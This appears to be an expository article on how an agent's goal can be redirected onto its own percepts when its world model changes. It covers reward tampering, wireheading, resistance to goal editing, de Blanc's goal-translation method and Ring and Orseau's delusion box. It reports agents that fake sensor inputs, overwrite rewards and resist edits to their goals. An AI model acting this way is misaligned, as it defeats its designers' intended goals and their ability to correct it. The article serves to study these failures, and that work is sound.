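# How a changed world model can redirect an agent's goal onto its own percepts

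## How a better world model can turn a goal back onto the agent's senses

An artificial agent can have a goal about the outside world, such as making diamonds, but it learns about that world only through sensors. If it later replaces its model of the world with a more accurate one, the new model may contain nothing that obviously corresponds to what it was pursuing, so the goal has to be reinterpreted. The goal could then come to refer to the sensor reading or internal pattern that used to accompany the real thing. Either way, the agent can satisfy its goal by controlling what it senses. AI safety researchers have worked on parts of this problem since about 2011, and philosophers of mind study the closely related question of what makes an inner signal stand for a distant object.

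The usual example is a machine that values diamonds. LessWrong's *ontology identification*, an entry on a forum and reference site about rationality and AI, uses diamond because chemistry supplies a crisp definition: carbon atoms, each bonded to four other carbon atoms. Give the machine a webcam. When a diamond lies on the table, light bounces off it into the lens, the sensor converts the light into pixel values, and software converts the pixels into some pattern in memory:

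diamond → reflected light → camera → pixels → internal representation

Suppose the machine starts with a crude model of the world, containing a table, some objects, and a category D for the glittering ones. It has no cameras or photons in it, because the machine has never needed them to predict anything. Its goal is to have as much D as possible. Now, what was D? While the camera is honest, the gem, the light, the pixel pattern and the pattern in memory all turn up together or not at all. The old concept fits every link in the chain equally well. (If the crude model kept track of diamonds shut in a drawer, that counts against the pixels, since a drawer diamond produces none. It doesn't count against the pattern in memory, which was there the whole time.)

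*Environmental goals*, an article on Arbital, a reference site that covers AI alignment, describes the same situation with an untested toy model. A designer wants an apricot on a plate, and hidden variables E₁ to Eₙ describe the room, with E₁ standing for the apricot. During training, the designer limits the agent to a narrow range of actions. Within that range, only the first few variables change and the reward exactly equals E₁, so learning to get the reward is the same as learning to produce apricots. Later the range widens and other variables start to change. Some of their values, about which the training data provides no evidence, yield the reward with less effort and no apricot.

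An equal fit is the best case for the gem. Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* describes a person who labels strawberries by pressing a button, then slips on a banana peel and accidentally labels a scarf. A theory about whatever presses the button can explain the scarf label, but no theory about strawberries can. Once the record contains errors like this, concepts further down the causal chain fit it better.

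### Crisis and rebinding

In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, gives the standard set-up. At each step, the agent receives an observation, which is a noisy and incomplete function of a world state it cannot see, and picks an action. The world then moves to a new state that depends on the old state, the action and chance. A percept is whatever reaches the agent through its input channel at one step, including any reward signal. The agent's world model, or ontology, is its representation of what exists, how that changes and how it produces percepts. This model can be wrong; for example, a pizza drone with a mislabelled map still has a world model. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and the agent tries to maximize the expected value of that number.

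A problem arises when the rule refers to things that exist only in the old model. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, De Blanc (2011) imagines an agent that uses classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. Its designers then give it a quantum model, which may contain no reference to atoms. The goal is now undefined, a situation called an ontological crisis, and the agent can't plan until something repairs the goal. People have these crises too. LessWrong gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God and finds that a whole set of aims no longer makes sense.

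Most people keep their values when their understanding of physics changes, though, so why wouldn't the diamond machine? Demski and Garrabrant suggest in *Embedded Agency* (2019) that human values depend on high-level models of things like tables and chairs, so a new theory of quarks doesn't affect those values. They add that they would like to know what happens when the high-level model itself changes. The diamond machine faces that problem because the model it is replacing is the only one it had.

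Repairing the goal means deciding which parts of the new model its old terms refer to, which is called rebinding. For a machine that learns nuclear physics, the common-sense rebinding takes "carbon atom" to mean a nucleus with six protons. But the diamond machine's new model also contains a lens, a sensor, a cable and the machine's own memory, and the state of each was always correlated with D in the past. Rebinding D to the pixels or to the pattern in memory redirects the goal onto the machine's percepts.

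### Tampering, goal editing and redirection

Quite different events could lead to a photograph of a diamond being taped over the webcam, and people who discuss the subject often fail to distinguish them.

The simplest case is tampering, where an agent that already valued a signal finds an easy way to produce it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) models this with a small grid on which an agent earns reward for each diamond in its latest view of a goal area. One tile adds a fake diamond to the agent's view, like a picture stuck to the lens. The highest-scoring plan is to visit that tile until fakes fill the view, then go to the goal area.

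The general name for this is wireheading, which means getting a high score by controlling the signal meant to indicate success, without achieving that success. The word alludes to the rats in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (Olds and Milner, 1954). According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1999), Olds had noticed that a rat with an electrode in its brain kept returning to the spot where it had last received a shock. Everitt and colleagues recount that rats that could press a button for the current forgot to eat and sleep.

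Trained software does this too. The agents in *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), trained with a common reinforcement-learning algorithm called PPO, could refill their own "satiation" signal. In both tasks they did so instead of solving the task, even though solving it was the optimal policy. A modest penalty for refilling made them return to the task. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) distinguishes wireheading from other reward hacking. A better measure fixes the problem when an agent exploits a badly chosen one, but a wireheading agent interferes with the measuring itself, so the remedy is to keep the signal out of its control.

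Goal editing is a change to the rule that scores outcomes. In another grid from Everitt and colleagues, two parameters set the values of rocks and diamonds, and the agent can switch either between −1 and +1 by standing on a tile. An agent that maximises whatever reward it will receive sets both to +1 and collects rocks along with the diamonds. This could also be called tampering, since reward was already its aim. An agent that scores the future with its current rule gains nothing by switching the values. If it also foresees that its later self will act on the new rule, it has a reason to prevent the change. So an agent with a settled goal about the world tends to resist goal editing, because the edit would lead to outcomes that score worse under its present goal.

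In redirection, the machine acquires a better model and uses it to conclude that D refers to "this pixel pattern". The camera and the wording of the goal stay the same. The machine uses the photograph only afterwards, as a competent way to pursue the goal as it now understands it. A tampering agent would have used the photograph as soon as it knew how, but the diamond machine had no preference for pictures over gems until the new model led it to reinterpret its goal.

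### Why redirection can look legitimate

The redirected machine has no false beliefs. It knows that the photograph is paper and that the table is bare, and it understands carbon chemistry, so teaching it more facts about diamonds does not correct its goal. Experiments may even make the problem worse, by an argument that Arbital gives for the strawberry case. Suppose the machine tests whether D means gems or pixels by taping up a photograph and checking whether its D-detector fires. The detector fires, which favours pixels, but the test has interfered with the channel that was supposed to return the answer.

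Comparing the goal's text before and after the model changes doesn't help much either, because the same text can come to specify a different goal. Everitt and colleagues give an example in which a reward function takes the agent's beliefs as input. One predictive model encodes "90% sure that the state is 1 rather than 2" as the pair (0.9, 0.1), and its replacement encodes the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). The reward function now encourages the opposite behaviour, though neither it nor the environment has changed. In this example the goal changes because of how the belief is formatted, not because of how the goal is interpreted.

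An agent that resists edits to its goal may not resist this change, either. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hibbard makes updating the utility function to match an improved model part of the agent's definition, rather than an action the agent selects because it scores well. An agent defined this way never uses its old goal to evaluate the rebinding, though Hibbard also warns that it might calculate that it should get rid of the updates.

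The machine can't just decline to rebind its goal. A LessWrong entry argues that rebinding decides a question of value, and gives the example of carbon-14, which bonds like ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. The original goal doesn't settle whether carbon-14 counts. A companion entry, about "rescuing the utility function", imagines creatures who value warmth in the world and then learn that heat is only particles jostling. They could decide that there is no real warmth and stop caring, or they could start caring about the jostling instead. Both responses are internally consistent, so the creatures can't choose between them on grounds of coherence.

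The entry recommends that, by default, an agent that discovers X consists of Y should value Y as it valued X. This seems to be the best argument against redirection so far. Diamonds consist of carbon nuclei and electrons, not the pixels they cause in a camera image, so an agent that followed the default would never shift its goal onto the pixels.

The default works only if the model shows what things are made of, and some models are opaque. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent with unlimited computing power, considers every computable explanation of its percepts and maximises expected reward. These explanations are arbitrary programs, and as LessWrong points out, nobody has a general way to find diamonds inside such a program. Only the program's output, the predicted webcam stream, has a known format.

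The other weakness appears in the entry's treatment of mistaken theories. Suppose the creatures had believed that warmth was a fluid, caloric, and had come to value the fluid itself. On the LessWrong entry's account, they should return to what they cared about before the bad theory instead of looking for whatever most resembles caloric. That seems right for the creatures, because the story stipulates that they want the world to be warm and wouldn't settle for feeling warm. Nobody has stipulated this kind of preference for the diamond machine, so without its crude theory of glittering objects, it may well be left valuing the pixel pattern.

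### Where the designer puts the goal

How far this can happen depends on what the utility function takes as input. Everitt and Hutter (2016) compare the main options in a common notation in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*. A made-up choice shows how these options differ. The diamond machine can either dig, which puts a diamond on the table with probability 0.6, or tape up the photograph, which always produces diamond-like pixels but no diamond.

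Model-based utility is a function of the states the agent infers with its model. The value of an action a is Σ B(s | a) u(s), where B(s | a) is the probability the agent assigns to ending up in state s, and u(s) is the utility of that state. Digging has a value of 0.6 and taping has a value of 0. The formula doesn't include the reward signal, so a chess agent of this kind tries to reach a winning position on the board, not just to make a sensor report one.

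Everitt and Hutter stress the drawback that somebody has to write u by hand, over internal states that may be unreadable. The diamond machine has a further problem because u covers only the states of its current model. Hibbard acknowledged in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that a designer's specification may match nothing in the model the agent learns, in which case the agent fails or keeps searching. Since a good model of the room includes the camera, a function of the camera's state is also a function of the model's states. Model-based utility removes the motive for tampering once u refers to the right thing, but it does not determine what u should refer to after the model changes.

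A designer can also leave the goal unknown and have the agent infer it from evidence. Daniel Dewey proposed this in 2011. LessWrong's *value learning* summarises the proposal as an agent that considers all possible utility functions and weights each by its probability. Suppose the agent considers two, "gems" and "pixels", and gives "pixels" a probability of p. Digging scores 0.6 under either, because a diamond on the table also shows up on camera. Taping scores p. The agent therefore tapes once p exceeds 0.6, and by its own criteria it has learned its goal. Footage from an untampered camera never changes p, because both goals predict the same footage, so p stays at the value set by the designer's starting assumptions.

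Everitt and Hutter found a related weakness in agents that infer the goal from reward. After a reward r, the utility of the state, averaged over the utility functions that remain plausible, is exactly r, so the agent behaves like an ordinary reward maximiser. Their remedy is to allow only actions after which the agent's forecast of its reward agrees with its beliefs about utility. For example, a chess agent with three possible rewards and no idea which positions win has beliefs about utility that give a reward of 1 a probability of one third. Its forecast for a rigged sensor gives that reward a probability of one, so the agent is not allowed to rig the sensor. This protects the evidence from tampering, but it takes the set of states as given and so does not prevent rebinding.

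The remaining option is observation-based utility, which is computed from percepts alone. If seeing diamond-like pixels has utility 1, digging scores 0.6 and taping scores 1. AIXI has this kind of utility function, since it maximises the values in its reward channel. De Blanc remarks that this avoids ontological crises, because the set of possible percept sequences is the one part of the agent's ontology that does not change. A goal stated over percepts therefore stays well defined however often the model changes. This assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors, and De Blanc leaves the case of replaced sensors to others. The drawback is that the agent's goal is about its percepts from the start, as it would have been after redirection. The agent therefore has every reason to use a delusion box, a device that lets it replace its observations with ones it chooses.

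De Blanc rejects this solution. He argues that people who build agents care about what happens in the environment, and that any reward signal is only a proxy for that. He would rather write what they care about into the utility function than leave it in an external system that the agent may try to manipulate. But this defines the goal over the states of a model again, which brings back the crisis, so he looked for a rule for translating the goal from the old model into the new one.

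## The corridor: translating a goal by matching predictions

De Blanc's rule treats each model as a predictor of what the agent will see. Each state of the new model takes its value from the old states that behave most like it. Nobody has to interpret the new model's states, which would be a great help with models too opaque to understand.

The rule covers only small "finite state models". These follow the set-up in the introduction, but with a fixed number of hidden states and a fixed list of possible observations, called sensor symbols. Each action x has a transition matrix Tˣ, whose columns give the probability of each next state from each current state. An output matrix A has columns that give the probability of each sensor symbol in each state. Below, T₀ and A₀ belong to the old model, and T₁ and A₁ belong to the new one.

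The designer wrote a utility function U over the old states. De Blanc looks for a map φ that takes a new state and returns its old equivalent, so that the agent can translate first and then look up the value. This combined function is written U∘φ. Two models rarely line up one to one, so φ may hedge and return a probability for each old state. The value of a new state s is then

Σ φ(i | s) U(i), summed over the old states i.

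If s translates to a state worth 1 with probability 0.7 and to a state worth 0 with probability 0.3, then s is worth 0.7. Every new state gets a value this way, which ends the crisis. If two new states translate to the same old state, each gets that state's full value.

### What makes a good translation

De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how their states are labelled. If the models have the same structure, φ should be the one-to-one match between them (an isomorphism), and if they have nearly the same structure, φ should be close to an isomorphism. He reasons that both are models of the same reality, so both should resemble it and therefore each other.

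To measure this, he adds a second map, φ⁻¹, from old states to new ones. Despite the name, it need not exactly reverse φ. The test comes from bisimulation, a computer-science idea in which each model can stand in for the other. Translating a state from the new model into the old one, predicting the result of an action there, and translating that result back should give the same answer as predicting directly in the new model. The same should hold in the other direction, and both models should give the same predictions of what the agent will see.

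Reinforcement-learning researchers use the same idea to compare states within a single model. *Plannable Approximations to MDP Homomorphisms* (2020) describes a distance between states that depends on how the environment behaves, not on input features, and notes that exact bisimulation is too strict to be very useful. The reinforcement-learning version also requires matched states to have matching rewards. De Blanc can't require this, because he is trying to find the value of the new states.

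He measures disagreement with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a true distribution P and an approximation Q it is

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(k) log(P(k) / Q(k)), summed over the possible results k.

The divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical. If P makes a result certain and Q gives it a probability of one half, the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69 with natural logarithms, which all the figures below use. If Q gives the result a probability of 0, the divergence is infinite. For two matrices, de Blanc adds up the divergences of the columns. He then chooses φ and φ⁻¹ to make this total as small as possible:

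Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

(The formula in his paper has an extra map in each of the two sensor terms, which gives matrices of the wrong shape, so the version here follows his prose.) The first two terms measure how well the old model approximates the new one, taking the new one as the truth. The last two swap the two models.

### Four cells become five

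His worked example is an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and if it walks into an end wall, it stays where it is. It sees one of three things: the left end, the right end, or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so U is 1 for that cell and 0 for the others. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five cells.

De Blanc thinks that the agent should obviously still go to the right end. With some stretching, he allows, it might stop one cell short, since the corridor is longer than it expected. He ran a simple hill-climbing search ten times from random starting points. The search got stuck at several different local optima, and the best of them gave this translation:

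| New cell | Old equivalent | Translated value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | cell 1 | 0 |
| 2 | cell 2 | 0 |
| 3 | cell 2 or cell 3, about half each | 0 |
| 4 | cell 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | cell 4 | 1 |

So the agent walks to the real right end. The translation also loses little information. A middle cell of the old corridor, translated into the new model and back, maps to itself about 85% of the time.

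The rule's sensor terms tie the goal to new cell 5 because the agent sees the same thing there as it did at the old right end. In this corridor, that is also the cell the designer had in mind. New cell 4 is three steps from the left wall, just as the old right end was, but the agent sees a middle cell there rather than a right end.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, says that it would take too much computation for large models, and hopes that others will find better methods. He suggests that, in practice, a programmer could write the goal for one readable model and have software translate it into a family of other models before anyone turns the agent on.

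### A picture of the right end

In a variant of the example that de Blanc did not consider, the agent's new model has the same four cells as the old one, plus a state P in which a still picture of the right end covers the agent's view. Moving left or right has no effect in P. The sensor has the same three symbols as before, and in P it always reports the right end.

The value of P depends on its column in the sensor term D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ). In the new model, the agent in P sees the right end with probability 1. In the old model, only one cell produces this view, so the translated prediction assigns that view probability q, the probability that φ translates P as the old right end. The column adds −log q to the term, which is infinite if q is 0. Any map without zeros has a finite total, so the best map must have q above 0. Since the old right end is worth 1 and everything else is worth 0, the translated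 value of P is q, and the picture gets some of the goal's utility however the agent comes to be in front of it.

That leaves open whether q is large or tiny. The transition terms don't push q down, at least for a picture with no way in or out, even though a real right end responds when the agent moves left and a picture doesn't. The best map found by hand calculation has a total cost of about 4.75 and values the picture at 1, as much as the real right end. Shifting a little of P's translation to any other old cell raises the cost, because no other old cell looks like the picture. The mismatch in movement affects φ⁻¹ instead, which translates the old right end as the picture a quarter of the time, and the cell next to it as the picture a fifth of the time.

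The argument assumes that, in the old model, no other cell can look like the right end. If a middle cell had a 1% chance of producing that view, translating the picture as a middle cell would add log 100, or about 4.6, to the sensor term. That penalty is large but finite, so a map could in principle give the picture no value. The argument also assumes that some state in the old model can produce the symbol the agent sees when it looks at the picture. Suppose the sensor had a fourth symbol, for a picture frame, which no state in the old model could produce. Every possible φ would give that symbol a probability of 0, so the sensor term would be infinite for every map, and the method would return no translation instead of one that rejects the bad forgery.

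Much of this comes from the choice of divergence, which de Blanc doesn't defend. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one reader asked why he used this measure, given that it isn't symmetric. If the measure had an upper limit, a map that didn't account for the picture would get a fixed penalty instead of an infinite one. But matching the picture with the one old cell that looks the same would still give a lower penalty.

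### A headset that simulates the corridor

Another invented example is a headset that simulates the whole corridor and responds to the agent's moves, which makes it a better imitation than a still picture. The new model has eight states: four real cells, R1 to R4, and four simulated ones, V1 to V4. Suppose for now that the agent starts in one of the two corridors and that no action takes it to the other.

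Swapping the two corridors, so that every R becomes a V and every V an R, leaves all the tables unchanged. *Sample Complexity of Equivariant Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this kind of redundancy in ordinary learning problems, where two states can have separate table entries yet be equivalent under a symmetry. De Blanc's cost depends only on the tables, so any map that favours the real corridor has a mirror image that favours the headset and has the same cost. A rule that ignores labels therefore gives no basis for choosing between them.

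In this example, none of the maps with the lowest total is lopsided, so a search that reaches the lowest total can't land on a lopsided map, wherever it starts. Each old cell has two counterparts, and φ⁻¹ must divide its probability between them. An even split minimizes the total, but each of the sixteen predictions (eight states, two actions) then puts only half its probability on the correct state, which adds log 2 to the total. No map can therefore have a total below 16 log 2, or about 11.1. A map reaches that figure only if every other term is 0, and the sensor terms are 0 only if R4 and V4 both translate entirely to the old right end. Every map with the lowest total therefore values both the real right end and the simulated one at exactly 1.

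This assumes that the way into the headset is symmetrical as well, as it trivially is when there's no way in. It would also be symmetrical if the agent had a third action, say nodding, that took it from any real cell to the matching simulated cell and back again. (The old model would need to include nodding, as an action with no effect, because de Blanc keeps the set of actions fixed.)

A more realistic headset would break the symmetry between the two corridors. Suppose that nodding puts the headset on permanently. The old model predicts that nodding does nothing, which is true inside the headset and false in the real corridor, so the simulated corridor is now the better match. By the same calculation as before, the best-matching φ⁻¹ translates each old cell as the simulated one with probability two thirds and as the real one with probability one third. A removable headset could favor the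 real corridor instead. If the agent walks along the simulated corridor and then nods to take the headset off, it finds itself back where its body was standing. Nodding never moved the agent in the old model, so this counts against the simulated states. Neither result depends on which corridor is real.

The agent's discovery about the real corridor can also make the headset the better match. Suppose the real corridor has five cells, as in de Blanc's example, while the headset still shows four, perhaps because somebody programmed it from the old floor plan. The agent again starts in one corridor or the other. When each corridor is compared separately with the old model, the headset matches perfectly, with a mismatch of 0. The real corridor can't match perfectly, because translating predictions about five cells into four and back loses information. The map that de Blanc printed has a total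 mismatch of about 6.9, and no map can get below about 2.2. By this measure, the headset is the part of the new model that best fits the agent's old idea of "the corridor", because what the agent correctly learned about the real corridor makes the real corridor a worse match.

De Blanc's rule doesn't quite address that question, though, because φ translates every new state separately. The sensor terms therefore pull both right ends towards a value of 1, and his agent would be roughly indifferent between the two corridors. An indifferent agent that can choose where to start will take whichever goal is easier to reach. From the left end, the simulated goal is three steps away and the real one is four. For the agent to prefer the headset outright, a designer would have to require that the old corridor have a single counterpart, the best-fitting one. That would be a natural requirement to add,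 since the designer presumably meant one particular corridor.

None of this depends much on corridors. A rule that matches predictions uses only the probabilities of moving between states and of making each observation. A perfect imitation has the same probabilities as the original, so the rule assigns them the same value unless they differ in how the agent gets in or out. Changing the divergence or running a better search would not help. Another commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc* thought that looking for a specific algorithm was doomed, or at least highly premature, when so many hard philosophical problems were unresolved. That seems about right for the headset, because the algorithm works as designed and the missing piece is a reason to care which corridor is real.

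### Telling the method what corresponds to what

Somebody could supply the missing information. *Jointly Learning Consistent Causal Abstractions Over Multiple Interventional Distributions* (Zennaro, Drávucz and colleagues, 2023) does this for a related problem. In its example, two laboratories study lung cancer. One laboratory's causal model includes smoking, tar deposits and cancer, and the other's leaves out the tar. The researchers know which variables in the two models correspond, and the method learns how the values of those variables correspond. It looks for a map under which intervening in the detailed model and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating first and then intervening in the simpler model.

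This is close to de Blanc's bisimulation test, and the search is hard for the same reason: the number of possible maps grows very quickly with the size of the models. Zennaro and colleagues address this by letting the map take intermediate values and improving it gradually. They measure misfit with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which has an upper limit. They tried the method on real data on coatings for electric-vehicle batteries, from laboratories in France and the UK that wanted to pool their expensive experiments.

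With the headset, the equivalent would be to tell the method in advance that the old corridor corresponds to the R states. That works only if the person supplying this correspondence can find the real corridor in the new model. Two laboratories can discuss what their variables mean, but a designer may not know which states are the R states in a model that a machine has learned for itself. De Blanc's rule was attractive because it seemed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

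Requiring an exact translation doesn't help either. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) defines an ontology translation as a linear function that turns one model's description of a situation into exactly the other model's description of it. If the old model described standing at the real right end and standing at the simulated one in the same way, an exact translation must also give both the same description.

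### Concepts that more than one source of data reveals

Another reply is that the corridor agent has suspiciously little evidence. A concept that shows up in several independent places might be harder to confuse with an imitation. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) work out when a concept in one model is guaranteed to reappear in another.

They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about some data but explain the data with different hidden variables, or latents. For present purposes, Alice can be the agent before it changes its model and Bob the same agent afterwards. The data come in at least two parts, X₁ and X₂. Alice's latent is "natural" if it meets two conditions:

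- Mediation: for anyone who knows the latent, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to work out the latent, and so is X₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas in a closed container is the standard example. You can work out the temperature from any reasonably large chunk of the gas, and once you know it, knowing the exact positions of the molecules in one chunk doesn't help you predict those in a distant chunk.

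Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's latent is natural and Bob's latent satisfies mediation, then Bob's latent determines Alice's. Mediation means that Bob's latent contains whatever X₁ and X₂ have in common, and this includes Alice's latent because it can be worked out from either part. The result also holds approximately. In one of their examples, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of a thousand and notes whether heads or tails was more common in each. The first batch's majority can be worked out from the second batch except when the coin is close to fair, which leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. The theorem then implies that the coin's bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

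They also prove a converse that bears directly on redirection. Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent, because X₁ trivially adds no information once he knows all of it. An agent whose entire picture of a room is the feed from one webcam does this. Alice can be sure that even this Bob can express her concept only if it is recoverable from X₁. It must also be recoverable from X₂, because Bob might have used that instead. So natural latents are the only concepts that every such Bob can express.

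This does exclude the pixels of a single camera. Suppose the diamond machine from the introduction also has a second webcam and a weighing scale, and there's a diamond on the table half of the time. On half of the days, chosen at random, someone tapes the photograph over the first webcam. The second webcam and the scale each reveal whether there is a diamond on the table. But when the table is bare, neither reveals whether the first webcam shows a diamond, because that depends on the tape. On average, either source leaves half a bit of uncertainty about what the first webcam shows. So the diamond is a natural latent over those two sources, but the first webcam's picture isn't.

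The example only works because the photograph was taped up often and didn't affect the other two instruments. If the machine's model assigned zero probability to the photograph, it would predict that the first webcam shows a diamond exactly when the scale registers one, and both concepts would meet the conditions. (Raw pixels would still fail, because the second webcam can't reveal every speck of dust on the first one's lens, but the machine's category D was never that detailed.) So the conditions distinguish the gem from its image only for an agent that already expects one to appear sometimes without the other.

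The theorem also fits an ontological crisis awkwardly. It assumes that Alice and Bob make identical predictions about X₁ and X₂, but an agent usually replaces its model because the new one predicts better. The four-cell and five-cell models, for example, disagree about how many steps it takes to cross the corridor. Wentworth and Lorell allow the agents to disagree about other data, so one can look for parts of the world where the old model was already right. They told readers of *Natural Latents* on LessWrong that the guarantee doesn't always hold when the predictions agree only roughly, but that a version based on Solomonoff induction, which predicts by weighing computer programs, still does.

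None of this rules out the headset. By the redundancy condition, an exact natural latent can be calculated from X₁. A complete simulation supplies the same X₁ and X₂ as the real thing, so the calculation gives the same result. Adding instruments makes imitation harder, because a photograph of a diamond won't produce the right reading on a scale. But if the agent reads its scale through the headset, the simulated scale will register the simulated diamond. The guarantee that the concept carries over into the new model doesn't help, because the same concept also applies inside the headset. A reader of *Natural Latents* commented that people often care about things that typical sensors don't determine, and the authors agreed.

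An agent that puts the headset on may remember doing so, and its data then differ from what they would have been in the real corridor. If only the moment of entry reveals the headset, the agent can't tell from its later data alone whether it is in a simulation, so that fact fails the redundancy condition across the entry data and the later data. With two independent recordings of the moment of entry, the fact would meet the condition, and the agent would have a robust, translatable concept of wearing a headset. It still wouldn't have a reason to take the headset off, because the old model contained no headsets and the old goal therefore gave no value to being without one.

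## The delusion box: agents that can rewrite their observations

The corridor agent had a goal about a place, yet it became indifferent between the real right end and a simulated one. Many artificial agents have goals about percepts from the start, so a headset is a useful tool for them. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) worked out which agents would use such a tool and how sure they would have to be that it exists.

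### A box between the world and the agent

Their model splits the agent's surroundings in two. An inner environment produces an observation oᵉ, which then passes through a "delusion box" on its way to the agent. The box applies a function d, so the agent sees

o = d(oᵉ).

At each step, the agent chooses an action ⟨d, aᵉ⟩, where d is a program for the box to run and aᵉ is an ordinary action in the inner environment. At first the box runs the identity function, which passes every observation on unchanged. For the diamond machine, aᵉ could be a stroke of the spade, and d could correspond to the photograph over the webcam. The box represents any shortcut that gives an agent control of its own inputs, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers reward.

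The agents are variants of AIXI. Each starts with a prior weight for every computable environment. If h is the history of actions and observations so far, ρ(h) is the total weight of the environments consistent with h. The agents plan in the same way, by choosing the action with the highest expected utility over future steps. They differ only in their utility functions and in how much each future step counts:

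| Agent | Utility after history h | Steps that count |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | the latest reward, between 0 and 1 | the next m steps, equally |
| Goal-seeking | 1 at the step where its observations satisfy the goal, otherwise 0 | all future steps, each worth half the one before |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if it predicted the latest observation correctly, otherwise 0 | the next m steps, equally |
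| Knowledge-seeking | −ρ(h) | only the step m steps ahead |

None of these agents knows at first that its actions have two parts. Ring and Orseau assume that each agent has explored enough that its probability for the existence of a box, P(DB), is as high as the argument requires. They offer "statements" supported by "arguments" rather than theorems with full proofs, and several of the steps are rough bounds.

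### Three agents that use the box

The reinforcement-learning agent's reward is part of what it observes, so it can program the box to replace every reward with 1, the maximum. Suppose that honest work in a world with a box earns r̄ per step on average. Ring and Orseau compare a pessimistic value for using the box with an optimistic value for leaving it alone. If the agent tries to use a box that doesn't exist, they credit it with nothing. If it works honestly and there is no box, they credit it with the maximum. Per step, this gives:

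- Using the box: more than P(DB) · 1
- Leaving it alone: less than P(DB) · r̄ + (1 − P(DB)) · 1 = 1 − P(DB)(1 − r̄)

Using the box is certain to be better once P(DB) is at least 1 − P(DB)(1 − r̄). Collecting the P(DB) terms gives P(DB)(2 − r̄) ≥ 1, so the agent uses the box no later than when

P(DB) > 1/(2 − r̄).

If honest work earns an average reward of 0.5, the agent uses the box by the time it is two thirds sure that the box exists. If honest work earns 0.9, the threshold rises to 1/1.1, or about 91%. A higher average reward from honest work delays the switch, but only the maximum reward (r̄ = 1) rules it out.

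The comparison favors not using the box so heavily that a realistic threshold would be much lower. Suppose the agent plans 100 steps ahead, earns 0.9 per step without the box, and loses one step's reward if it tries the box and finds nothing there. By trying, it gains (1 − 0.9) × 100 = 10 if the box exists and loses 0.9 if it doesn't, so it should try once P(DB) is above about 8%.

For the goal-seeking agent, the lengths of two routes matter. Let |o⁺| be the length of the shortest string of observations that satisfies the goal, and let l be the number of actions that it takes to produce satisfying observations honestly. The box can output the shortest string directly, which is worth more than P(DB) · 2^(−|o⁺|). The honest route is worth at most 2^(−l). The agent therefore uses the box no later than when

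P(DB) > 2^(|o⁺| − l).

Suppose the diamond machine's goal is to see one image of a diamond, and honest digging takes ten steps. Then |o⁺| is 1, l is 10, and the threshold is 1/512. If honest digging takes only two steps, the threshold is 1/2. If both routes have the same length, the threshold is 1, so the argument gives the agent no reason to use the box.

These numbers are low because the agent is impatient, with each step of delay halving the value of success. For a patient agent that discounts by 1% per step, the same bound for the ten-step dig is 0.99⁹, or about 91%. But the bound again assumes that the agent can no longer succeed after a failed attempt at the box. If a failed attempt instead loses the patient agent one step, after which it can start digging, it should try the box once P(DB) passes about 10%.

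The argument that a prediction-seeking agent will use the box is based on how many errors it makes while learning. A good predictor makes roughly −log₂ ρ(q) errors before it settles on an environment q with prior weight ρ(q), because each error eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. The agent can use a box once it learns that its environment has one, even if it hasn't identified the exact environment. This takes fewer errors because the many environments with boxes together have far more weight than any one of them. If their total prior weight is 2⁻¹⁰ and the true environment's is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the agent makes about 10 errors before it believes in the box and about 1,000 before it identifies the true environment. It will therefore program the box to output something predictable long before then.

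The reinforcement-learning agent overwrites only its reward and still receives everything else its sensors report. Ring and Orseau compare this with human drug use, except that the agent keeps its ability to reason. The other two agents have to replace their observations, which blinds them to the world.

### The knowledge-seeking exception

The knowledge-seeking agent has the opposite aim to the predictor. Its utility, −ρ(h), rises whenever an observation rules out environments. Suppose its prior covers eight equally likely environments. Four have a box and four don't, and within each group the environments differ only in what a drawer contains. If the agent programs the box and sees the programmed output, it rules out the four environments without a box, and ρ(h) falls from 1 to 1/2. Programming the box again rules out nothing, because the agent would see the programmed output in all four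 remaining environments. If the agent instead sets the box to pass observations through unchanged and opens the drawer, only one environment remains, and ρ(h) falls to 1/8.

So the agent may use the box now and then, but it has no reason to use it all the time. Ring and Orseau state that the optimal knowledge-seeking agent "will not consistently use the delusion box". Their statement applies to an agent that already knows how its environment works, and they only expect a learning agent to behave similarly. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, an interview by Muehlhauser (2013), Orseau explained more simply that an agent can't add new knowledge to its environment because it already knows what it would be adding. He suspected, but wasn't sure, that knowledge-seeking might be the only non-trivial utility function that nobody can fake in this way.

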